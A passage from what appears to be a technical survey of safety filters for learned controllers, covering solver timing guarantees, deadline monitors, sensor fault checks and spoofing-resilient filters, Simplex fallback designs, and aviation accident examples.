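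$$N_{\max} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(2n/\epsilon)}{-2\ln\left(1 - 0.2348/\sqrt{2n}\right)} \right\rceil$$

iterations. For four variables and a tolerance of one in a million, that is 92. The formula contains neither the state nor the weights, so the limit still applies when both change at every step.

A barrier condition is not a limit on a single variable, so most safety filters don't fit this form directly. Wu and Braatz (2025), in *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n^3) Time Complexity*, convert general problems by turning their constraints into penalties. *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises departures from the predicted motion. As with slack variables, the converted problem always has a solution, so a filter that uses either conversion needs a separate test for whether the original problem is infeasible.

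In the 2026 paper's simulated wave-control problem with 1,040 variables, the proven limit was 2,079 iterations, but the method never needed more than 76. The paper converts operations into seconds using the processor's average speed, so the resulting time is not a guaranteed maximum. The longest measured run took 2.16 ms on a desktop computer, well within the 10 ms the controller has to answer. If that run took 76 iterations, 2,079 at the same pace would take about 59 ms, so the iteration limit does not prove that every run will meet the deadline.

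Wu and Braatz also limit the amount of arithmetic. They replace the most demanding calculation in each iteration with a series of small updates and prove a limit on the total number of updates. They note that an execution-time certificate still requires a processor with predictable timing.

### Active-set methods: testing every kind of problem

An active-set solver keeps a working set, a list of the constraints it currently treats as equalities. It solves the resulting linear equations, adds or removes a constraint, and repeats these steps until the solution needs no further change. The number of iterations can theoretically grow exponentially with the number of variables, but it is usually far smaller in practice.

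*A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (2020), by Arnström and Axehill, shows how to find the exact worst case for a particular controller. The analysis follows the solver on all possible problems at once and separates two problems into different regions whenever they would lead to different changes in the working set. All the problems in each final region therefore go through the same sequence of working sets. In the braking example, there are two such regions, one on either side of 20 m, and one test problem from each would be enough.

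In *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*, Arnström, Broman and Axehill (2023) used these regions to find execution times. If the working set alone determines which instructions the processor executes and which memory addresses it reads, every problem in a region takes the same number of clock cycles. Engineers can then run one problem per region on the real processor and take the longest time as the worst case.

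The method was tested on a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, with 10 variables and 20 constraints. The analysis took 14 seconds and produced 89,149 test problems, which the processor solved in about ten minutes. The slowest needed 136,809 cycles. A million random problems were then run, and each took exactly the predicted number of cycles.

The usual alternatives did worse. A static analysis tool, which works from the program code and a model of the processor, gave a limit of 5.7 million cycles, about 40 times too high. At 100 million cycles per second, that would be 57 ms instead of 1.4 ms, and the braking vehicle's designer would reject an adequate filter. Random testing can underestimate the worst-case time, which is dangerous. The controller's problems vary in eight dimensions, and 89,149 points spread evenly over them amount to only about four per dimension, so testing can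 easily miss a small region where the problems take longer to solve.

The exact method has its own drawbacks. When the controller planned 14 steps ahead instead of 10, the number of regions rose to 1.5 million. Arnström and colleagues could discard about a third of them, but processing the rest still took two and a half hours. The theory also requires the state to affect only the limits of the constraints, not their coefficients. Barrier filters for nonlinear machines often break this condition, as the braking filter does with its coefficient $v/4$.

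### A 29-gram test

Wikner and colleagues tried the method on a controller that runs close to the limit of its hardware. It flies the Crazyflie 2.1, a 29 g quadcopter with a 168 MHz processor. The controller uses a model with 12 state variables, predicts 15 steps ahead, and computes motor commands 500 times a second, so it must finish each computation within 2,000 µs. It is a predictive controller, not a safety filter, but it solves the same type of quadratic program (QP).

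The first analysis covered a large box of states, which gave about 1.18 million test problems, some of which took longer than 2,000 µs to solve. A random sample of the same size missed the worst cases and could have given the impression that the controller always met its deadline.

Many states in the box were combinations that a real flight would never reach. Wikner and colleagues therefore fitted a tilted box to the states recorded in a flight and widened it to five times the recorded range in each direction. The worst-case time in this smaller set was 1,375 µs.

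With the same settings, however, the drone flew well away from its target altitude. Retuning the controller to correct this invalidated the timing evidence, even though the solver was unchanged. Reducing the controller's penalty on motor effort from 900 to 100 improved the tracking, but the analysis then found states within the recorded range in which the solver would miss its deadline. At a penalty of 50, the drone visibly missed deadlines in flight and dropped below its target height at the end of a descent.

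The 1,375 µs figure is not a formal guarantee. The drone runs a real-time operating system, so Wikner and colleagues relaxed the assumptions about the processor's state at the start of each calculation. They also did not account for the chip's limited numerical precision, which could change the solver's sequence of steps. *Lift, Partition, and Project* (2022), also by Arnström and Axehill, extends the analysis to rounding errors but requires more computation beforehand. The 1,375 µs figure also covers only states inside the fitted box, and a strong gust could push the drone outside it.

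### Caches, interrupts and shared processors

A limit of 92 iterations does not limit how long each iteration takes, and the same instructions can take different amounts of time on the same chip. Processors keep recently used data and instructions in a cache, a small, fast memory. If another program has just filled the cache with its own data, the filter has to fetch everything again from slower memory. Many processors also start an instruction before the previous one has finished, so how long it takes depends on the instructions before it.

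Arnström and colleagues emptied the instruction cache before every run so that each run began in the same state. They also assumed that nothing interrupts the solver, which is untrue on many machines because the processor may pause the filter to read a sensor or run a more urgent program.

Suppose the filter needs 20 ms of processor time, and a more urgent program on the same processor needs 14 ms in every 25 ms. At worst, the filter finishes after 48 ms, just within its 50 ms period. If a software update raises the urgent program's need to 16 ms, that program can interrupt the filter a third time. The filter then finishes after 68 ms at worst, even though its code and iteration count haven't changed. *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) divides this worst-case response time, which includes the interruptions, by the control period and rounds up to find how many periods late a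 command can be. Here, 68 ms divided by 50 ms is 1.36, which rounds up to two periods.

### The whole path from sensor to brakes

The deadline in the safety case runs from the measurement to the brakes, and the filter may take up only a small part of it. An invented budget for the braking vehicle might look like this:

| Stage | Time allowed | What could make it late |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and state estimation | 18 ms | many objects to track at once |
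| Network inference | 15 ms | another program on the same processor |
| Safety filter | 3 ms | a combination of constraints missing from the timing tests |
| Communication bus | 10 ms | a command that just misses its slot and waits for the next |
| Total | 46 ms | |

Each stage needs an upper limit on how long it takes. If each of the four stages were on time in 99.9% of periods, a command could be late in up to 0.4% of them, or 288 times an hour. Making the filter twice as fast would save only 1.5 ms of the total time.

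A plain neural network performs the same operations for every input, so the amount of computation is easy to bound. A planner that generates proposals until one passes a check has no such bound unless the designer adds one. In either case, the filter should start on schedule and use the fallback controller if no proposal has arrived.

Brakes also take time to act. If the braking force builds up evenly over 100 ms, the effect is about the same as a further 50 ms of delay, which adds another half metre to the stopping distance. The motor drive's control period is so short that even the time for signal conversion has to be counted. Wabersich and colleagues subtract the filter's 28.04 µs from the 150 µs period, which leaves 121.96 µs for reading the currents and driving the output.

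### The deadline monitor

A proof about timing depends on assumptions that a hardware fault can break, so a machine still needs its deadline monitor. The monitor should have its own clock and preferably its own processor, because a frozen processor cannot report a missed deadline. The monitor should also check the age of the measurement behind each command. Otherwise, a command computed from an old reading would pass if it arrived on time.

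The monitor has to act before the deadline, because a fallback command also needs time to reach the brakes. In the budget above, the command takes 10 ms on the bus and has to arrive within 50 ms of the measurement, so the monitor has to send it by 40 ms if the filter hasn't answered.

If the designer doesn't specify what happens when the filter misses its deadline, the old command usually stays in effect. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) explains that the late program has not updated the buffer from which the actuator reads its command, so the actuator uses the previous value. The designer has three main alternatives to this default.

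**The filter can use an intermediate solution** if its algorithm can stop early and still return a permitted command, as in the drone safety layer of Findeisen and colleagues. The active-set solver on the Crazyflie doesn't meet all the constraints until its last step, so stopping it early gives a command that breaks at least one of them. The breakpoint sweep has the same weakness, but before starting it, the filter can compute the command with every actuator at its most helpful limit in one pass, store it, and return it if time runs out.

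**The filter can keep the previous command after checking it.** Checking a command against the barrier condition takes far less time than finding a new one. If the vehicle was braking at 3.4 m/s² from 14 m, the condition requires 3.42 m/s² one period later, so the old command falls only slightly short. If the vehicle was coasting, the condition requires 3.6 m/s² and the old command provides no braking. Setting the command to zero, another common choice in control software, would release the brakes.

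**Handing over to the fallback controller** is the right choice when the filter has no checked command ready, and the only one available when the main processor has failed.

The designer must also decide what to do with a late calculation. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) describes two strategies, Kill and Skip-Next. Kill ends the calculation at the deadline, so the next one starts with a new measurement, but that one may also be late if the problem is just as hard. Skip-Next lets the calculation continue through the next period, so its answer is out of date. For example, a filter that started calculating when the vehicle was at 14 m would output 3.4 m/s², but after 100 ms of coasting the vehicle is at 13 m and needs 3.8 m/s².

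Many controllers can tolerate an occasional missed deadline. *Real-Time scheduling* notes that allowing some misses can even improve control, for example by making a shorter control period possible. Research on such systems often focuses on stability, meaning that the machine settles back to its target after a disturbance. Stability is too weak a requirement for the braking vehicle, which could hit the obstacle before it settles. Its safety case has to convert missed periods into distance. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels half a metre in each missed period, so a margin of 1 m covers two in a row.

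The timing analysis is still necessary with a monitor. If the filter misses one deadline in 100,000, the monitor triggers about every 83 minutes of driving. If the response were full braking each time, the car behind would face a new hazard, and the fallback controller would have to run far more often than its designers may have assumed.

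## How can the sensors that measure danger be checked independently?

A command can reach the brakes on time and satisfy every constraint in the filter, but still be wrong because it was based on an incorrect distance. Suppose the range sensor reads 1 m too long. The vehicle is moving at 10 m/s and starts full braking when the sensor reads 12.5 m, the distance it needs to stop. The true distance is 11.5 m, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s. A command that arrives 100 ms late would cause the same impact, but here the deadline monitor detects nothing because the command was on time. At the moment of contact, the sensor still reads 1 m, which is the distance the vehicle needs to stop from 2.8 m/s. The recorded margin $h$ therefore stays at zero from the start of braking to the impact, and the log shows no breach.

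### One sensor, three jobs

The safety argument can depend on the distance reading in three places. During training on the real machine, the reading determines the cost signal, so if it is a metre too high, the policy learns that braking a metre too late carries no penalty. In operation, the filter uses it to calculate how much room is left. In evaluation, it determines which runs count as violations. The same error affects all three, so comparing them with each other won't reveal it.

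A collision leaves visible damage even if the sensors miss it, but a temperature violation may not. If a temperature sensor in a cooling plant reads 3 °C low, the plant could run 3 °C above its limit for months without recording a violation.

More testing with the same sensor can't reveal violations that the sensor misses. Three thousand hours without a recorded violation bound only the rate of recorded violations, not the real rate. The evaluation therefore needs an instrument that neither the policy nor the filter uses. For example, the braking vehicle could be tested on a surveyed track with a contact switch on its bumper. A simulator avoids the problem because it provides the true distance, but its results therefore don't show what a faulty cost sensor would do.

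### What small errors do to a trained policy

Early work on this question looked only at the policy's input. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested simulated robots that had learned to run or circle with few violations. At every step, an attack program altered each number in a robot's observations by at most 0.05 or 0.025, depending on the robot, and searched within that range for the most damaging observation. One version looked for the observation that would lead the policy to the action with the highest predicted cost, and another for the one that would lead it to the action with the highest predicted reward.

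On a task in which a car runs between two boundaries under a speed limit, the average cost per episode rose from 0.16 to 184, and the two versions did equal harm. The car's reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so an operator who watched only task performance would have seen an improvement. A policy trained under a cost limit gives up some reward to stay within it, so an attack that raises the reward tends to push the policy over the limit.

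Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the extra cost from altering a single observation:

$$\Delta J_c \le 2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the error, $L$ measures how sharply the policy's choice of action changes with its observation, $p_s$ is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state in one step, and $C_m$ is the highest cost of a step. With $C_m = 1$, $p_s = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is $200L\epsilon$. The extra cost is therefore guaranteed to stay below one unit only if the action probabilities shift by less than half a percentage point across the whole error range. That is hard to achieve for a policy that must switch from coasting to braking within a few metres.

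Their remedy was to train the policy under attack. In the running task, this reduced the cost under attack from 184 to almost zero and lowered the normal reward by about 10%. In a task where the car circles inside a boundary, the cost under the reward attack fell from 89 to 9, but the normal reward dropped by 40%.

Sensor faults often build up over time, and recent work has begun to model this. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker change the error only gradually from one step to the next, with an allowance that grows as the attack continues. It trains a network to estimate the worst cost that such errors could cause, and makes the policy keep this estimate within the cost limit. It also adds two constraints on the pattern of rewards.

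| Task | Training method | Cost under time-linked errors | Cost under the older maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | No robust training | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| | Trained under the older attack | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| | TCRL | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Ball, running | No robust training | 241.5 | 10.6 |
| | Trained under the older attack | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| | TCRL | 1.6 | 6.6 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under time-linked errors in all four tasks tested, although its advantage over the older robust method was much smaller in the two tasks with a car. Under the older attack, it had a higher cost than the older method in all four. So each method did best against the errors it was trained on. The new attack also may not have been the worst possible one. It was supposed to lower the reward as well as raise the cost, yet the TCRL policies received higher rewards under attack than without it, by 18% in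 one task. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policies' cautious strategy, but it could also mean that the attack was weak against them.

Random noise is usually much less harmful than a deliberate attack. In the same experiments, it barely changed the cost of the policy without robust training in three of the four tasks, but raised it from 0 to 55 in the fourth.

Robust training is useful, but it does not replace a check on the sensor. A policy trained to tolerate errors of up to 10 cm has no guarantee against an error of 1 m. Both papers alter the policy's observations while the simulator still computes the cost from the true state, which is how they could measure a cost of 184. On a real machine where the policy and the cost measurement share one sensor, the error that causes violations could also keep them from being recorded.

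### Matching checks to faults

A check that easily catches one kind of sensor fault can miss another entirely. The examples below again use a vehicle that approaches a fixed obstacle at 10 m/s and measures the distance every 50 ms.

| Fault | Example | Check that can catch it | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Every reading is 1 m too long | A sensor with a different measuring principle | Rate limit |
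| Drift | The error grows by 1 cm per second | A second sensor, or a physical model over a long period | Rate limit |
| Stuck value | The reading stays at 20 m | A physical model: the distance should fall by 0.5 m per period | Range limit |
| Dropout | No reading arrives | Age stamp | Range limit, if the last value stays in memory |
| Delay | Each reading is 100 ms old | Age stamp set by the sensor itself | Age stamp set on arrival |
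| Spike | 20 m, then 60 m, then 19 m | Rate limit | An average over a long period |
| Blind spot | The sensor does not see a black obstacle at all | A sensor with a different measuring principle | Every check on that sensor alone |

Range and rate limits are the simplest checks. A valid distance reading to a fixed obstacle cannot be negative, exceed the sensor's reach, or fall by much more than half a metre in one period at this speed. An age stamp records when the sensor took the measurement, so the filter can reject old data or correct for the distance travelled since.

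The physical model uses other measurements to predict the next reading. If the wheels measure half a metre of travel, the distance reading should drop by half a metre. This check catches a stuck value almost at once. It also catches a scale error, because a sensor that reads 5% too long shows a drop of 10.5 m for every 10 m travelled. But the wheels measure only changes in distance, so the check can't detect a constant bias. To detect one, the vehicle needs a second source that measures the distance itself.

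### A residual test, with numbers

Most comparisons of this kind use a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value predicted from other information. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the check raises an alarm.

Suppose the vehicle has a radar and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The residual is the radar's distance minus the lidar's. When both work, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, follows a normal distribution, and is independent from one reading to the next. With 72,000 readings an hour, the choice of threshold has large effects:

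| Rule for an alarm | False alarms | Chance of missing a 1 m bias | Chance of missing a 0.5 m bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual above 0.6 m | 194 per hour | 2% | 69% |
| One residual above 0.8 m | 4.6 per hour | 16% | 93% |
| One residual above 1.0 m | 1 per 24 hours | 50% | 99% |
| Average of ten residuals above 0.35 m | about 1 per 450 hours | close to zero | 0.9% |

The miss probabilities apply to a single test. At the third threshold, a 1 m bias escapes half the tests but would probably still trigger an alarm within a few periods. A 0.5 m bias would take about 8 seconds on average to trigger one, and the vehicle could reach the obstacle well before then.

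Averaging makes the test much more sensitive, but it delays detection. Ten readings take half a second, during which the vehicle travels 5 m. Larger faults are detected sooner. A sudden 1 m bias pushes the average above 0.35 m after about four readings.

Real sensors are harder to check than this example suggests. Heavy rain can disturb many readings in a row, which makes averaging less effective, and large errors are often more common than in a normal distribution. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold from recorded data, including data from bad weather.

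The smallest error that the test reliably catches also limits how tight an error bound the safety case can support. Goal G2 in the braking vehicle's claim tree is that the measured distance is never more than 0.5 m too long. If the test reliably catches only biases of 1 m or more, and nothing else limits the error, the bound in G2 must be raised to 1 m, and the vehicle must start braking half a metre earlier.

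### Voting, and two cases from aviation

When two sensors disagree, the difference between their readings does not show which one is wrong. For an obstacle ahead, the vehicle can act on the shorter distance. It will sometimes brake unnecessarily, but it will overestimate the distance only if both readings are too long.

This shortcut fails when an error in either direction is dangerous. If the sensor reading for an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too low, the aircraft may stall. If the reading is too high, the computers may push the nose down unnecessarily. With three sensors, the controller can use the median, which is 5° for readings of 4°, 5° and 50°. The median fails when two sensors err in the same direction, or when the logic that chooses between the readings has a gap.

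Comparing redundant sensors can still let bad data through, as happened on Qantas Flight 72 on 7 October 2008. The Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down twice, a few minutes apart, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report traced the dives to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which had begun to send brief spikes in its angle-of-attack data. The flight computers compared all three units and, when they detected a spike, held the last good value for 1.2 seconds before returning to current data. A second spike at exactly that moment got through, and the computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall.

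The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software, which could push the nose down automatically, used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21° too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated it and that the test after installation had not revealed the error. A software mistake had disabled the alert for disagreement between the two sensors on aircraft without an optional display. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, Ethiopia's preliminary report shows the left sensor jumping to about 75° while the right one stayed near 15°. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on both flights, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

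None of these aircraft was controlled by a neural network, and the controllers applied their programmed rules to false data. The Airbus data contained spikes, the Lion Air data had a constant bias, and the Ethiopian data had a sudden jump. A simple residual test between the left and right sensors would have exposed both 737 faults, and Boeing's later redesign of MCAS includes such a comparison. The Airbus already had one, but with a weakness that appeared only when two spikes occurred about 1.2 seconds apart. A test programme that injected one fault at a time would have missed it.

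### What makes a check independent?

A second sensor is a weak check on the first if the same event can disable both. For the braking vehicle, a reviewer could examine what the radar and lidar share.

If two sensors share a power supply, a voltage dip can stop both at once or make both restart with old values in memory. They may also share the processor that reads them, the cable that carries their data, or the mounting. A bent bumper, for example, turns two sensors mounted on it in the same direction. Two sensors of the same model have the same design faults, even if they come from different production batches.

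Physically separate sensors can lose their independence in software. Many machines combine all their sensor readings in an estimator that outputs a single position. A check that compares the radar with this position is partly comparing the radar with itself, so the residual will be smaller than the error. The check should use the raw readings instead.

Calibration is easy to forget as a source of shared error because it happens before the machine runs. If technicians calibrate both sensors against a wall that is 1 m closer than their drawing shows, both will read 1 m too long on every trip, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

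Training data plays the same role for learned detectors. Two networks from different teams may both miss an overturned lorry if neither team's data contained one. Using a camera for one and a lidar for the other reduces the overlap in what they miss, but if people labelled the lidar data by looking at the camera images, anything they missed is missing from both sets of labels. This is a good reason to pair a learned detector with one that involves no training.

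Even complete separation inside the vehicle leaves the surroundings in common. Fog weakens both cameras and lidar, while radar copes better with it.

### Commands that are safe for every plausible state

Voting picks one value and discards the rest. A more cautious design keeps every state that could be the true one and requires a command that is safe in all of them. Several papers from 2025 develop this idea for sensors under attack. The mathematics also covers accidental faults, because it assumes only that at most $s$ of the $p$ sensors are wrong and that the set of faulty sensors does not change. The errors can have any size or pattern.

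The filter then works as follows:

1. Take every possible group of $p - s$ sensors.
2. For each group, calculate the machine's state from its recent readings and the recent commands.
3. Run that state through the model of the machine. If the result contradicts the group's own readings, discard the group.
4. Keep the remaining states as the list of plausible states.

At least one group contains only healthy sensors, so the true state is always on the list. The length of the list depends on how redundant the sensors are. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) summarises the thresholds for linear systems without noise. The list is finite if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any $s$ sensors are removed; otherwise, it can be infinite. If they still determine the state after any $2s$ are removed,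 the list contains only the true state.

If at most one of a set of identical range sensors can be wrong, a single sensor leaves any distance plausible, and two sensors leave at most two plausible distances. With three sensors, the two that agree must be right.

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, build the list into a safety filter for nonlinear machines. The filter picks the command $u$ closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the barrier condition at every plausible state $x$:

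$$h(F(x,u)) - h(x) \ge -\gamma(h(x)) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all plausible } x$$

$F$ predicts the state one control period later, and $\epsilon$ is a margin for what happens between samples.

This caution narrows the range of permitted commands. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s on the dry road, and one range sensor reads 14 m while the other reads 20 m. At 20 m the filter would accept any braking between 1 and 4 m/s², but at 14 m it needs at least 3.4 m/s². To be safe in both cases, the vehicle must brake at between 3.4 and 4 m/s², which reduces the width of the permitted range from 3 to 0.6 m/s².

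When there is danger on both sides and two sensors disagree, there may be no command that is safe for both readings. For example, suppose a drone is flying between fences at −3 m and 3 m, and the command $u$ is its velocity in m/s. With a gain of 1 per second, the barrier conditions at position $x$ are $u \le 3 - x$ and $u \ge -(3 + x)$. If one sensor puts the drone at 2.9 m, it may fly at up to 0.1 m/s towards the near fence and 5.9 m/s away from it. If a second sensor puts it at −2.9 m, only commands between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s are safe for both positions. An allowance of 0.2 m for noise tightens the conditions to $u \le -0.1$ and $u \ge 0.1$, which no command meets.

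Tan and colleagues prove that the filter always has a solution when redundancy leaves a single exact state. When several states remain, their theorem guarantees safety only if the filter never becomes infeasible, which they say is hard to check in advance. The version that allows for model errors assumes feasibility even with the higher redundancy. As with Tomashevskiy's fallback, the difficult part of the safety claim is assumed rather than proved.

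The filter was tested on a simulated vehicle with five measurements, which were two position coordinates, the heading, and the distance and direction from a fixed point. Any three of these, with their rates of change, normally determine the vehicle's state. The attacker falsified both position coordinates so that the vehicle seemed to have started with a heading about 11° from the true one, enough to put it 2 m to the side after 10 m of travel. The measurements sent to the remote controller showed the vehicle following its planned curve, while the real vehicle left its permitted band, which extended 3 m either side of the centre line. With the new filter, the vehicle stayed inside the band, and the filter intervened only near the edge.

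In this example, three measurements no longer determine the state if the vehicle stands still or moves exactly along one of the axes. For many vehicles, standing still is the safe state, so the filter would lose the ability to determine the vehicle's state just after bringing it to a safe stop.

### From the simulation to a real drone

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, flew a version of this filter on a real quadcopter. The quadcopter had to stay inside a square reaching 3 m from the centre in each direction, while following a path that came within 20 cm of the edge. The filter received two copies of each horizontal position and velocity and assumed that at most one measurement was wrong. They falsified one copy of the quadcopter's position in four ways: a constant 2.5 m, random noise, a quarter of the true value, and a shift of 1.5 m.

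With an ordinary safety filter, the constant value, the scaled reading and the shift all sent the drone out of the square, but the noise did not. Once the experimenters switched on the new filter, the drone returned to the square and resumed its route. They switched it on only after the attack had begun, so the flights with violations show that the filter can bring the drone back but don't show whether it can stop the drone from leaving.

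The shift was the only fault that clearly restricted the drone's movement afterwards. The drone kept further away from one side of the square, probably because the filter cannot rule out a constant shift, which is consistent with the drone's motion. When the drone is really at 1.5 m, the false copy might already place it at the 3 m limit, which makes up to a quarter of the square's width unusable.

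When the filter had no solution, the drone received a command of zero velocity. This is reasonable for a hovering drone inside a fence, but it also needs sensors, because the flight controller must measure velocity to hold it at zero. In these tests, the false data affected only a copy of the measurements on a separate computer, so the flight controller still had good ones.

The second data stream wasn't independent either. The drone carried two flight controllers, each with its own satellite receiver and motion sensors, but for the reported flights Tan and colleagues duplicated the first controller's output and falsified one of the duplicates. The experiment therefore tested the filter's logic under a known fault, but not how much two real sensors differ when both are working correctly, which determines how much noise the filter must allow for. They list tests with independent estimates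 as future work.

More sensors also mean more groups to examine. Five sensors with two possibly wrong give 10 groups, but twenty with five possibly wrong give 15,504, and the filter must check them all within each control period. In their paper on linear systems, Tan and colleagues note that finding all plausible states is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large problem. An existing shortcut splits the system into parts and takes a majority vote on each, but it needs at least $2s + 1$ sensors that can observe each part. With fewer, the correct sensors may not form a majority. Tan and colleagues instead compute a cautious bound on the barrier condition without listing the states. This is faster but rules out more commands, which restricts how the machine can move.

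### A simple detector that checks a learned one

All of these methods compare numbers, such as distances or angles. For a camera-driven car, the more serious fault is often an obstacle that the network doesn't detect. There are too many plausible scenes to list, so another approach is to add a second detector that is simple enough to analyse.

Perception Simplex does this for obstacles on the road. A learned system drives the car, while a separate layer groups lidar points into objects by their geometry, without any training. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe the condition under which this detector is certain to find an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$:

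$$y \ge kx + b$$

The constants $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of $k = 0.02$ and $b = 0.1$ m, the detector would find an obstacle half a metre high from 20 m away. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance from 12.6 m/s, ignoring delays and margins. The detection guarantee therefore limits the car's speed. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer brakes the car to a full stop.

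This guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and it assumes that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. The detector also can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may stop for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

Synergistic Simplex is meant to reduce these unnecessary stops by having the two layers exchange information. In one direction, the safety layer reports the missed obstacle to the learned planner, which can then propose a new route. The safety layer checks that route and brakes if it is still unsafe. This adds little risk as long as the check is sound and the car can still stop if the new route is rejected.

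The safety layer also uses information from the learned system, which is more controversial than the other direction. It uses the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to respond to an obstacle. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues allow this on the condition that lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's output. They prove that an error in obstacle detection alone then cannot cause a failure. They also show that the guarantee would fail if the safety layer used any output on which the learned obstacle detector depends, because one error could then disable both detectors.

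What happens when lane and obstacle detection fail together? Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error leads to a system failure by itself, $f_2$ the probability that an uncorrected obstacle error does, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The paper gives these probabilities of failure:

| Design | Probability of failure when both are wrong | With $f_1 = 0.1$, $f_2 = 0.9$, $f_3 = 0.5$ |
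|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ | 0.91 |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ | 0.505 |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety in this case. With the invented values in the last column, however, it is five times that of Perception Simplex. How much this matters depends on how often the two outputs fail together. The proof requires only that neither output feeds into the other, not that they fail independently. In the tested system, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so low sun could hide an obstacle and distort the lane markings in the same frame.

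The tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and scenario. The experimenters imitated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
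| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The simple detector clearly prevented the collisions in this scenario, and the lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops. But ten runs without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 26%, and all were in clear weather without traffic. The evaluation also assumed correct lane detection, so it didn't measure the risk of relying on it. In a separate simulator, where the planner could respond to the safety layer's warnings, the car steered around the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

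Perception Simplex and its successor check only software. The learned system and the simple detector use different algorithms, but both rely on the lidar, and Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails. If the lidar overestimates distances by 1 m, the simple detector still finds the obstacle but places it 1 m too far away, so the car brakes too late. To catch that error, the car needs a radar or another source with its own calibration.

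## What should take over outside the neural network?

A failed sensor check, an infeasible program and a missed deadline all leave the machine without a reliable command, so a fallback controller has to supply one. For the braking vehicle, this controller simply applies the brakes fully. Once started, it doesn't need the distance sensor, the filter or the network, though the hard part is deciding when to start it.

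### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed for conventional control software. An advanced controller, which nobody has fully verified, normally runs the machine, while a simpler, verified fallback controller stands by. A decision module chooses which of the two commands reaches the actuators. (Perception Simplex applies the same division to obstacle detection.)

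Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, report that in the original Simplex design, the fallback controller stayed in control after a handover until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. Their version uses a neural network as the advanced controller, lets it regain control automatically, and retrains it while the fallback is in control.

The decision module relies on the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. Phan and colleagues define it as the largest set $R$ with these properties:

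$$s \in R \Rightarrow f(s, \beta(s)) \in R, \qquad R \cap U = \emptyset$$

Here $\beta(s)$ is the fallback's command in state $s$, $f$ gives the state one time step later, and $U$ contains the unsafe states. Under the fallback, a machine that starts in $R$ therefore stays in $R$ and never becomes unsafe.

The set depends on the fallback as well as the machine. If the vehicle's fallback braked at only 2 m/s² to be gentler on passengers, it would need 25 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of 12.5 m, so it would have to take over from the network much earlier.

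### When to switch

Suppose the decision module checks the vehicle every 50 ms, and a fallback command takes another 50 ms to reach the brakes. If the module leaves the network in control at one check, the fallback can't take effect until 100 ms later. The network may therefore keep control only if the vehicle will still be recoverable after those 100 ms, whatever the network commands in the meantime. With $F_\Delta(x, u)$ as the state after a time $\Delta$ under the commands $u$, the rule is

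$$F_\Delta(x, u) \in R \quad \text{for every plausible state } x \text{ and all permitted commands } u$$

The plausible states are those that the true state could be, given the sensor reading and its possible error.

This rule works because a passed check guarantees that the fallback can still succeed if the next check fails. The stored plan in a predictive filter works for the same reason. No earlier check provides this guarantee for the first one, so the machine has to start in a state that passes.

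At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop. The sensor may read up to 1 m too long, because comparing radar with lidar didn't reliably catch smaller errors from single readings. The vehicle travels another metre in 100 ms at constant speed, so the fallback must engage by the time the sensor reads 14.5 m.

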